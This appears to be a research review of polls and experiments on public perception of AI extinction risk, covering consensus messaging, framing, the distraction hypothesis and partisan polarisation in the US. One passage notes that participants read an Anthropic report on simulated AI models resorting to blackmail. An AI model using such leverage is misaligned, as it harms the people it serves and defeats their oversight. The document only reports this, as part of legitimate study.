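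Kahan objects more bluntly, in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, that people who saw the message in the original 2015 experiment did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that the model predicts indirect effects, which a study can find even when the overall effect is too small to detect. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a campaigner who wants more support for a law needs the message to increase support overall.

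The large first step is also open to doubt, because people who have just read "97%" may simply repeat it. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* assumed that every later answer at or near 97% was mere repetition and still found that the message reduced misperceptions. People who answered exactly 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than others did, which is hard to explain if they were only repeating a number.

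### What people infer about the experts

People who learn that nearly all experts agree could conclude that the experts are good at finding the truth, or that they share a bias. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) tested which conclusion people draw. They asked Americans to suppose that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, participants rated how likely the claim was to be true and how skilled and how biased the scientists were.

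In the 847-person control group, each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief by about a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Moving from an even split to 97% agreement would therefore raise belief by about 11 points. About 40% of that effect came from changed opinions of the scientists, mainly of their skill, although the share was only 9% in one of two follow-up samples. On average, participants saw scientists as more skilled when they agreed, but also as more biased.

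Individual responses varied a good deal. About a quarter of participants believed less in human-caused climate change as expert agreement rose, and 54% lowered their belief when it rose from 97% to 99%. Some of them may have found near-unanimity suspicious. But 42% also lowered their belief when agreement rose from 50% to 75%, where suspicion seems much less likely, so some of these reversals are probably noise from people moving a slider up and down. Participants also saw all five levels of agreement, which may have encouraged them to treat the level as important.

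Orchinik and colleagues gave another group a paragraph on the long history of climate science. This paragraph raised belief by about two points beyond the effect of agreement itself, apparently because it made the scientists who accept human-caused climate change seem more skilled. A paragraph on how scientific institutions limit bias had little effect on perceived bias. AI forecasters would find it harder to appeal to their field's history, because they are predicting something that has never happened and have no comparable record of success.

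### When experts disagree

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, varied how sure scientists appeared to be and then asked people whether they supported an environmental policy. Even modest dissent lowered support. This seems to conflict with the international study, where news of near-unanimity hardly affected support. One explanation is that people react to what surprises them. Većkalov's participants already thought most scientists agreed, so they learned little from the 97% figure, whereas a report of dissent would have contradicted their assumption.

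A second message in the international study fits that explanation. It added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but it had no more effect than the 97% figure alone. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that people already had a fairly accurate idea of the 88% figure, or that it leaves enough dissenters to be unconvincing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for AI because experts rarely reach even 88% agreement on any question about its risks.

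False reports that experts disagree can also distort what people believe. In the experiments reported in van der Linden's 2025 paper *The Gateway (mis)Belief Model*, misinformation about climate change lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, and lower estimates were associated with weaker beliefs about climate change and less support for action. The effects were generally in the direction the original model predicts, though they did not match it at every step. These results apply poorly to AI, because most reports that AI experts disagree are true.

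People also differ in how they explain a dispute. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2017) asked Americans why experts might disagree about 56 forecasts from seven fields. People who had little education or said they knew little about the topic most often blamed incompetence. Those who thought they knew more tended to blame financial or ideological bias. The most educated and cognitively able participants were most likely to say the world is complicated and partly random.

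Three people could read that AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk run from almost zero to above 50% and draw different conclusions. One might decide that the researchers don't know what they are doing, another that companies have paid for the low estimates or profit from the high ones, and the third that nobody can know yet. Only the third has a clear reason to want precautions against an uncertain danger. But Dieckmann and colleagues ran a survey, not an experiment, so they can't show whether a better explanation of the disagreement would change what people think about the risk.

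### What studies of AI have found

Researchers have begun to test the gateway model on AI, though not on its dangers. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (Science Communication, 2026) reports two experiments on messages about scientific consensus. The messages raised perceived consensus, which led to more favourable beliefs and more hope. These in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to tell others about it. Beliefs mattered more among people who doubted that scientists can work together effectively, and hope mattered more among people who thought they can.

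These experiments suggest that the public will listen to a consensus about AI, at least when it is good news, but they don't show that warnings work the same way. Hope played the role that worry plays in the climate model, and the outcome was support for more AI research, which someone alarmed by the technology might want to slow down.

The closest study of a warning is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). At a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026, they surveyed the audience before and after a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the 13-minute talk, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, spent about 35 minutes questioning Soares about his case and raising objections. One objection was that language models might be better able to understand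 human values than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the reported medians are midpoints. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up.

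| How much people had previously heard about the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern resembles the climate findings, in which consensus messages worked best on people who hadn't heard them before. The drop among experts means little because it comes from two people.

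People who go to an evening talk on a book with that title are not typical of the public, and this audience started with a median far above the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. The study also had no control group. Some people may have changed their answer because they had thought about the question for an hour, or because they felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, a possibility that Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

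The survey's main limitation is that everyone heard the same discussion, so it can't be used to isolate the effect of Kestin's objections. The audience's average confidence in its estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, which shows that people can hear a risk disputed and still become more confident in their opinion. They might have become even more confident, or more worried, if Soares had spoken unopposed.

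A 2023 YouGov poll came closer to testing the effect of disagreement. It randomly gave each of 1,000 American citizens one of three questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. With no background information, 57% supported a pause. Support was 61% among those told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one in a letter, and 60% among those also told that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research.

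The critics therefore seem to have made almost no difference. But each version went to only about 330 people, so the poll could easily have missed an effect of five points. YouGov also didn't describe the critics as experts. Nor did it ask how much people thought experts agreed, so we can't tell whether people noticed the disagreement and ignored it, or never saw the critics as experts.

Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, used a version that set "some" technology leaders against "other technology leaders", so that both sides had similar standing. Only 51% supported a pause. They suggest that their more neutral wording may explain the lower figure. That is possible, but theirs was a separate poll with a different sample, and a fifth of their respondents took a neutral position. Polls can differ by that much even when the wording stays the same. YouGov's question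 about the technology leaders' letter got 69% support in its first poll and 61% a little later.

### Why "experts agree" is harder to say about AI

The 97% figure describes scientists' answers to a yes-or-no question about something that is already happening. Extinction from AI would be a future event, so experts can agree that it is possible but differ greatly over how likely it is. The CAIS statement showed that they can also agree that preventing it should be a priority without agreeing on the odds. "Experts agree that AI extinction risk should be a global priority" may fairly summarize the signers' position, but a listener could easily think it means that experts expect extinction.

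Members of the public can also see AI extinction risk as a priority without thinking extinction is likely. In June 2023, Elsey and Moss's poll *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* found that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Yet the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was around 1%, and the median was 15%. The poll also found that 68% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all, so at least a quarter of adults agreed with the statement while hardly worrying about AI. If worry leads to policy support as it does in the climate studies, agreement without much worry may not produce much pressure for new laws.

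Another problem is that signatures show how many people endorse a statement but not what share of the field does, because nobody records who read it and declined. A survey can supply a percentage, but its designers still have to decide whom to ask. A comment on the forum question *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* points out that AI risk isn't an established field the way climate science is. Technical researchers know how the systems work, but their job is to work on particular problems, not to forecast AI's effects on the world.

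Communicators can still accurately report some agreement among experts. Most researchers in the 2023 survey wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and more than three-quarters of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Whether such figures would persuade an audience depends on what it already believed. A three-quarters majority is evidence of agreement to someone who thought the field was evenly split, but evidence of dissent to someone who assumed experts were nearly unanimous.

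News of disagreement could push opinion about AI in either direction, depending on what people already think experts believe. Hearing dissent about climate change usually reassures people, because most of them already think that scientists see a problem. But a person who thinks that only cranks worry about AI causing extinction might be alarmed to learn that nearly half of surveyed researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more.

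### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied what people are told about how much AI experts disagree on the risks, then measured both how much agreement they perceive among experts and what they themselves believe. Researchers could follow the design of the climate studies by giving everyone the same short account of the possible dangers and randomly assigning them to four groups. The first group would be told nothing about expert opinion. The second would read that most surveyed researchers want safety research to have higher priority. The third would read that researchers' estimates of extinction risk range from almost zero to above 50%. The fourth would read both statements.

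The researchers wouldn't have to invent any of this information, but they would want newer survey figures than those from 2023. Comparing the second and fourth groups would show whether disagreement over probability weakens the effect of agreement on priority. Another group could read the range of estimates with an explanation for it, such as the lack of data on an unprecedented event. This would test whether people are less inclined to dismiss a dispute once they know why it exists.

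Before and after reading, participants would estimate what share of experts want safety research to get higher priority and what probability of extinction a typical expert would give. If the second estimate rose among people who had read only about priorities, they would have mistaken a claim about priority for one about probability. Participants would also estimate the risk themselves, rate their own worry and the experts' skill and bias, and say whether they supported a specific measure, such as mandatory testing of new models. Repeating the questions a few weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

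The experiment would need roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, about the size of the climate message's effect on worry. Detecting an effect twice as large would take about 1,600 per group, still nearly five times the number who saw each version of YouGov's question.

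## Do particular words or frames change how people see AI risk?

In experiments, rewording a text about AI without changing its facts has had little measurable effect on people's opinions about AI, while changing its content has had a clearer effect. Even then, a single reading changes most opinions only a little. People who argue about the language of AI risk often don't distinguish changes of wording from changes of content.

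### Human-like language

Critics have long objected to language that makes AI sound like a person. They argue that readers will misjudge what a chatbot can do if a newspaper writes that it "thinks" or "hallucinates". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans with no background in computer science, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. After excluding people who failed a reading test, they had 815 responses.

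Two groups read neutral articles explaining large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two other groups read neutral articles explaining recommendation systems, which choose what people see on Netflix or Amazon. For each technology, the researchers prepared one version with as much language that made the AI sound human as possible and one with as little as possible. For the second version, they replaced verbs such as "thinks" with verbs such as "processes", and rewrote sentences to describe people using the AI instead of the AI acting alone. For example, they changed a statement that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" to one that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

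The questions produced 13 measures, covering who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, they found evidence on 12 of the 13 measures that human-like language made no difference. Their Bayes factors show that the results on those measures were between about four and nine times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. The result for the remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

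A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers are looking for. Hou and colleagues treated half a point on a five-point scale as small but meaningful, but that is a large effect to expect from changing verbs. When they halved that figure, the number of measures with at least moderate evidence of no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The experiment is much better evidence against large effects than against small ones. It also can't rule out that years of reading about machines that "want" and "decide" gradually change what people believe.

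A fifth group of 97 people read excerpts about AI's dangers, taken from a Center for AI Safety overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. This group's rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, while the other groups' ratings rose by 0.05 to 0.13. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 in this group and rose by 0.13 to 0.27 in the others.

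Hou and colleagues found no clear evidence that the warnings changed people's views on losing control of AI, although that was one of the warnings' main subjects. This may be because the researchers, to avoid repetition, used different statements before and after the reading, and the later ones were harder to accept. For instance, people rated the statement that AI can influence opinions before reading and the statement that humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off afterwards. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 among people who had read the warnings, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups. The warnings may therefore have raised concern about losing control, though Hou and colleagues don't report a test of that comparison.

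The warnings differed from the neutral articles in subject, tone and source, so nobody can tell which difference changed people's minds. After reading three alarming articles in a row, some participants may also have guessed what answers the researchers expected.

### Names for the technology

Hou and colleagues mention two earlier experiments that also found little effect from wording. In one, human-like descriptions of an AI system didn't change how much people trusted it. In the other, calling a car's AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" had no overall effect on how people judged the product. Both suggest that the effect of a word may depend on the technology and on what researchers ask about it.

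Judging by two polls from 2023, the description of AI might matter more than these experiments imply. In the April poll by Elsey and Moss, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023), 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. In a Monmouth University poll about two months earlier, only 9% did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Elsey and Moss suggest made hostile machines easier to imagine.

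But the answer options also differed. Elsey and Moss let people choose between several degrees of good and harm, and only 19% chose the neutral option, while 46% of Monmouth's respondents expected equal amounts of both. The share expecting more harm than good differed much less, at 31% in Elsey and Moss's poll and 41% in Monmouth's. So the large gap in optimism may be due more to the answer options than to the mention of thinking computers.

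Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. In 2023, 46% said the same about AI. Because AI is a technology, the broader question should get the higher figure. Opinion could have changed in three years, but the word "technology" may also make people think of less dangerous things. The 2026 survey was largely about phones, social media and privacy. Few respondents can have been thinking of nuclear weapons, which 70% of Americans in the 2023 survey considered at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

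### Hopeful and frightening accounts

Other experiments have compared hopeful and frightening accounts of AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes one within a nationally representative American survey. Some participants read a text presenting AI as social progress, while others read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Those who read about progress were more supportive of AI in questions about developing, funding and banning it. The researchers also showed some participants pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, but the pictures made no difference.

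In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans. A positive message made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation, and more supportive of subsidies for businesses that adopt AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 Science Communication article, *Framing affects support for the development of artificial intelligence in the United States*. Hou and colleagues cite the article as evidence that texts about risk can change how people see AI.

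These results are consistent with the finding on human-like language, because hopeful and frightening texts contain different claims about AI, whereas replacing "crafts" with "produces" gives readers almost no new information. Reading that AI could help the environment, for example, gives people a possible reason to support it. A metaphor such as Pandora's box is an intermediate case because it contains no facts about AI but implies that mistakes will be permanent.

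The change in policy opinions that Brodeur and colleagues found is more surprising, because consensus messages about climate change hardly change opinions on policy. Most people have heard about climate change for decades but have probably never considered whether AI helps or harms the environment. A new argument is more likely to change people's minds when they have no settled opinion.

### Do extinction headlines distract people from present harms?

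The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It is easy to test whether the public is distracted in this way. If so, people who have just read about extinction should care less about discrimination, misinformation or job losses.

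Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and the United Kingdom. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines and opening lines of real news stories in the style of the New York Times. Each participant saw five about catastrophe, five about present harms, five about AI's benefits or, in the control group, none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

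The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed average ratings. Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
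| AI's capability of causing present harms, 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven figures for present harms are positive, whereas they should be negative if catastrophe headlines distracted people from those harms. The exception, −0.42, came close to significance after correction. A similar result in the larger June study would have been a real sign of distraction, but the estimate there was slightly positive. Reading about catastrophe may even make people a little more worried about AI in general, since in the February study it significantly raised how capable people thought AI was of causing present harms.

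The headlines' effect on beliefs about catastrophe was also small. A rise of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 7% of the scale's range. People who had just read about catastrophe still rated present harms as more likely.

The only sign of distraction comes from the ratings of impact, which are hard to interpret. Participants rated existential risks and present harms as about equally significant if they were to happen. Taken literally, this means that human extinction would be about as serious as a wave of misinformation, which few people can believe. Some participants may have given lower ratings to outcomes they found far-fetched, or rated how much they cared about each subject instead.

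Participants who rate dangers separately also don't have to choose between them. They can give two dangers nine out of ten each, but a legislature has time to debate only a limited number of bills in a session. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to a choice, but they base their conclusion on the separate ratings.

Participants read only five headlines, once, so the experiments can't show what happens when stories about extinction fill the papers for months, or whether even the small changes last until the next day. A story about extinction may also replace one about biased policing software that readers would otherwise have seen, and the experiments didn't test for that. In the University of Zurich's press release on the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more cautious than the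 article's title, saying only that talking about distant dangers doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

Many critics worry more about talk of extinction distracting governments, funders and journalists than about it distracting ordinary readers. A review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether talk of extinction makes politicians focus on the future and whether that focus gets in the way of dealing with current harms. It concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction.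 That record is a reasonable answer to the claim that such attention has collapsed, but it can't show whether attention would have grown faster without the competition.

### Why comparing AI with nuclear war put people off

In the 2023 poll, 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a follow-up survey that asked a new sample to explain their answers. In that survey, 31% disagreed, and researchers sorted their comments by theme.

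| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection, that other problems matter more, came from about 11% of everyone surveyed. Many of these people were reacting to the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One called it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others named problems that the statement doesn't mention, especially climate change, so removing the comparison would not have satisfied everyone who raised this objection. Among people who disagreed with the statement, 43% of younger people gave this reason,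 compared with 28% of older people.

Rethink Priorities points out that people can read the comparison in several ways. It might mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it belongs in the same broad class of dangers, or only that it deserves a place on the list. Someone who rejects the first claim could accept the third. The comparison may also help, because without it readers might think a warning about "AI risk" is about lost jobs.

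The word "extinction" put off a different group, people who thought extinction was implausible but still wanted limits on AI. One of them wrote that AI "should be carefully used and monitored". A statement about severe harm might have won their support, but it would have been a weaker claim, and the original statement's drafters wanted to make extinction a respectable subject.

People who said AI wasn't a threat *yet* often treated that as a complete answer, without considering whether preparing might take years. One person thought so because Siri couldn't reliably take down text messages. These comments date from 2023, so people who judged AI by its failures then might give different reasons now.

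The survey doesn't show that the comparison with nuclear war reduced support for the statement. People who already disagree may object to whatever wording they are shown, and other people may have agreed *because* of the comparison. To find out, researchers would have to show a random half of a sample a version that ended at "global priority".

### One fear, many poll questions

Published figures for the share of Americans who think AI will end humanity range from 4% to 73%. The 2023 results in the table below come from Rethink Priorities, which also reports YouGov's figures. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the result of an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo. The two most recent results come from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).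 Quotation marks show the reports' exact wording, and the other entries paraphrase the question.

| Question | Pollster and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you about the possibility that AI will end the human race? | YouGov, 2023 | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction? (no deadline) | YouGov, 2023 | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction in the next 50 years? | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% at least moderately likely |
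| How likely is AI to cause human extinction in the next 10 years? | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Which of these is the most likely cause of human extinction? | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% chose AI |
| How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | YouGov for Yahoo, October 2025 | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| How likely is humanity to go extinct because of AI? | The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 27% likely |
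| How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The three Rethink Priorities results are the easiest to compare because they come from the same people. Extending the time frame from ten years to fifty raised the share who thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction from 9% to 22%. When asked for the most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. The 4% is consistent with the 22% because a person can think AI is moderately likely to cause extinction and still think another cause is more likely.

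YouGov's two results also come from one survey, which found similar levels of concern and perceived likelihood for AI but not for other dangers. For example, 42% were concerned about an act of God ending humanity, but 62% thought it at least somewhat likely. Presumably, some people expect such an end and aren't troubled by it. Elsey and Moss point out that "concerned" could mean that someone thinks an event is probable, thinks it would be terrible, or lies awake worrying about it.

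YouGov's 44% is harder to compare with Rethink Priorities' 22%. One question had no deadline, one used "somewhat likely" where the other used "moderately likely", and the samples differed. Any of these differences might explain the gap.

The October 2025 and June 2026 results both measure what people consider "likely", but they don't show that fear of AI halved in eight months. Yahoo surveyed all adults, while The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters. Yahoo's figure also includes everyone who chose "somewhat likely". The Argument summarises its question without quoting it, so its answer options may have differed.

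People can also answer "somewhat likely" without much conviction. In the Yahoo survey, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, but 61% thought the same of the statement that AI would "never surpass human intelligence" (Android Central, 2025). At least 24% must have given both answers. A machine could escape control without being cleverer than people, but it seems more likely that many respondents found each statement plausible as they read it and didn't compare the two.

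Quinnipiac's 73% is the highest figure partly because its question is the easiest to agree with. "Could" and "potentially" both allow for a remote chance, so a person who puts the risk at 1% might well be somewhat concerned. The poll also came soon after a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon introduced millions of people to the idea that AI researchers calculate the odds of extinction, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports. The difference between June's 27% and September's 73% therefore reflects both a change of question and a change in the news, and nobody can separate their effects. To track opinion over time, pollsters have to repeat the same question, as YouGov did for *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which reports a rise in concern since 2023 among liberals but not conservatives.

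Headlines can also reword poll results. On 16 September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. The same day, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), apparently reporting on the same poll, described seeing a risk as fear.

The Argument's headline that a quarter of voters "don't care" is a similar leap. These are the 25% of voters who think extinction from AI is likely but didn't name AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of them may have ranked it third. Still, the poll shows how little a belief in extinction affects people's priorities. If 27% of voters think extinction is likely and 25% think so but didn't name AI, only about 2% think so and did name it. That is about 7% of the people who expect extinction,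 hardly more than the 6% of all voters who named AI.

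## Are audiences splitting into camps over AI risk?

In the United States, liberals and conservatives have polarised over whether AI might end humanity. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov that this concerned them. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The gap grew from three points to seventeen and changed direction, almost entirely because more liberals became concerned.

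Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 20-point shift in the difference between liberals and conservatives. If each survey included about 300 people from each group, which would be normal for a poll of 1,000 Americans, chance alone would rarely shift the difference by more than about a dozen points.

It is harder to tell when liberals changed their minds. Concern among all Americans was 46% in YouGov's April 2023 polls, 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025). Liberals may have grown more worried over several years or within a few weeks. Because pollsters interview different people each time, some worried people may also have begun to call themselves liberal, though that could hardly account for a rise of 19 points.

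Other polls from 2026 found similar differences between the parties. In April, Fox News (2026) reported that 53% of Republican voters viewed AI favourably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a survey on 18–21 September. Each poll measured these opinions only once, so the results show that the parties disagree but not that they are moving apart.

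### Where the parties agree

In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with only about half of Republicans, so Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which reports the results, is only partly right to describe this worry as bipartisan.

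Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it did. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that the parties were level by June 2025, at 50% and 51%. The national figure barely moved between 2023 and 2025, so the gap probably closed because Democrats became more worried while Republicans became less so. If that trend continued, the parties' agreement in 2025 was temporary, and Democrats then became the more concerned party. YouGov's polling also shows conservatives slightly more concerned at first, and liberals much more concerned later.

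The national figure was 52% in the next reading, in June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks it down by age rather than party, and shows age groups converging. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share among those 65 or older was 59% in both years.

In October 2025, a study by the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 possible dangers of AI. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that participants' political leanings didn't predict their average rating. More conservative participants were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, but the study found no such pattern for the other 14 dangers. The article concludes that concern about AI has not yet been politicized.

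That null result is weaker evidence than it seems. The statistical model included three overlapping measures of conservatism (general, economic and social), which makes it hard to detect an effect of any one of them. The sample was small and came from an online recruitment platform. The study also averaged 16 worries, from scams to the suffering of AI systems, which could hide a divide over one of them.

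The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a better test of whether party gaps are growing, because it repeated its questions to largely the same people. It surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and 1,241 took part both times. The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who thought government had done too little to regulate AI went from 24 points to 22, and the gap on whether AI would be bad for the country went from 7 points to 5. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The small changes in the gaps could easily be chance. Four months is a short time, but the survey shows no sign that the parties were drifting apart in the first half of 2026.

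| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% |
| Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 46% | 37% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
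| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC in Fortune, October 2026 | about 75% | about 50% |

These results can all be true because the questions measure different things. A parent who dislikes chatbots in schools may be more concerned than excited about AI without believing that it could kill anyone. The gaps in the table are small on questions about how people feel, but large on questions about how severe the risks are, how fast companies should move and what government should do. YouGov's trend also compares liberals with conservatives, who are usually further apart than the parties because each party includes moderates.

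### Slowing down while China competes

A September 2026 poll for Politico shows that voters can agree about a danger and still disagree about what to do. The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune reported that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that equal shares of the two groups chose "almost certain".

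Pollsters also asked whether AI development should pause to reduce the risks because AI was already good enough, or whether companies should keep building it for the benefits.

| | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% |
| Pause development | 58% | 44% |
| Keep building | 28% | 40% |

Harris voters preferred a pause by 30 points. Trump voters preferred one by only four, a lead too small to be reliable in a subgroup. Trump voters were therefore more divided among themselves than a simple contrast with Harris voters would suggest. At least 16% of Trump voters and 12% of Harris voters saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause.

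That combination is consistent, because a person who expects China to build the same systems anyway may think an American pause would give up an advantage without making anyone safer. Politico reported that Americans were split over whether to slow down if it meant possibly falling behind, and that Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep a lead over other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes those findings, but they don't fully support its headline. One poll can't establish that a gap has grown, and people who oppose regulation for other reasons may mention China because it is a respectable argument.

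Competition with China doesn't always divide voters so evenly. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that manages AI's risks, and 2 in 10 rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group chose caution, though Democrats did so more often than Republicans. Voters could choose caution without accepting that the US would fall behind. Few people expect AI to help against China, either. In Annenberg's spring survey, only 4% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats thought it would have a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China", although some may have taken a negative effect to mean fiercer competition rather than an American defeat.

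Voters are much closer to agreement on safety standards than on a pause. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent standards even if that slows development, and 9% were opposed. Republicans make up roughly a third of American adults, so even if every opponent was a Republican, only about three in ten Republicans opposed the standards.

### Did political leaders cause the split?

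An elite cue is a signal to followers from a politician or other leader about their side's position. Few people have time to study AI, so a Republican might adopt Trump's view as a shortcut, and a Democrat who distrusts Trump might adopt the opposite. If cues caused the split, it should have appeared after leaders took clear, opposing positions and be widest among people who noticed those positions.

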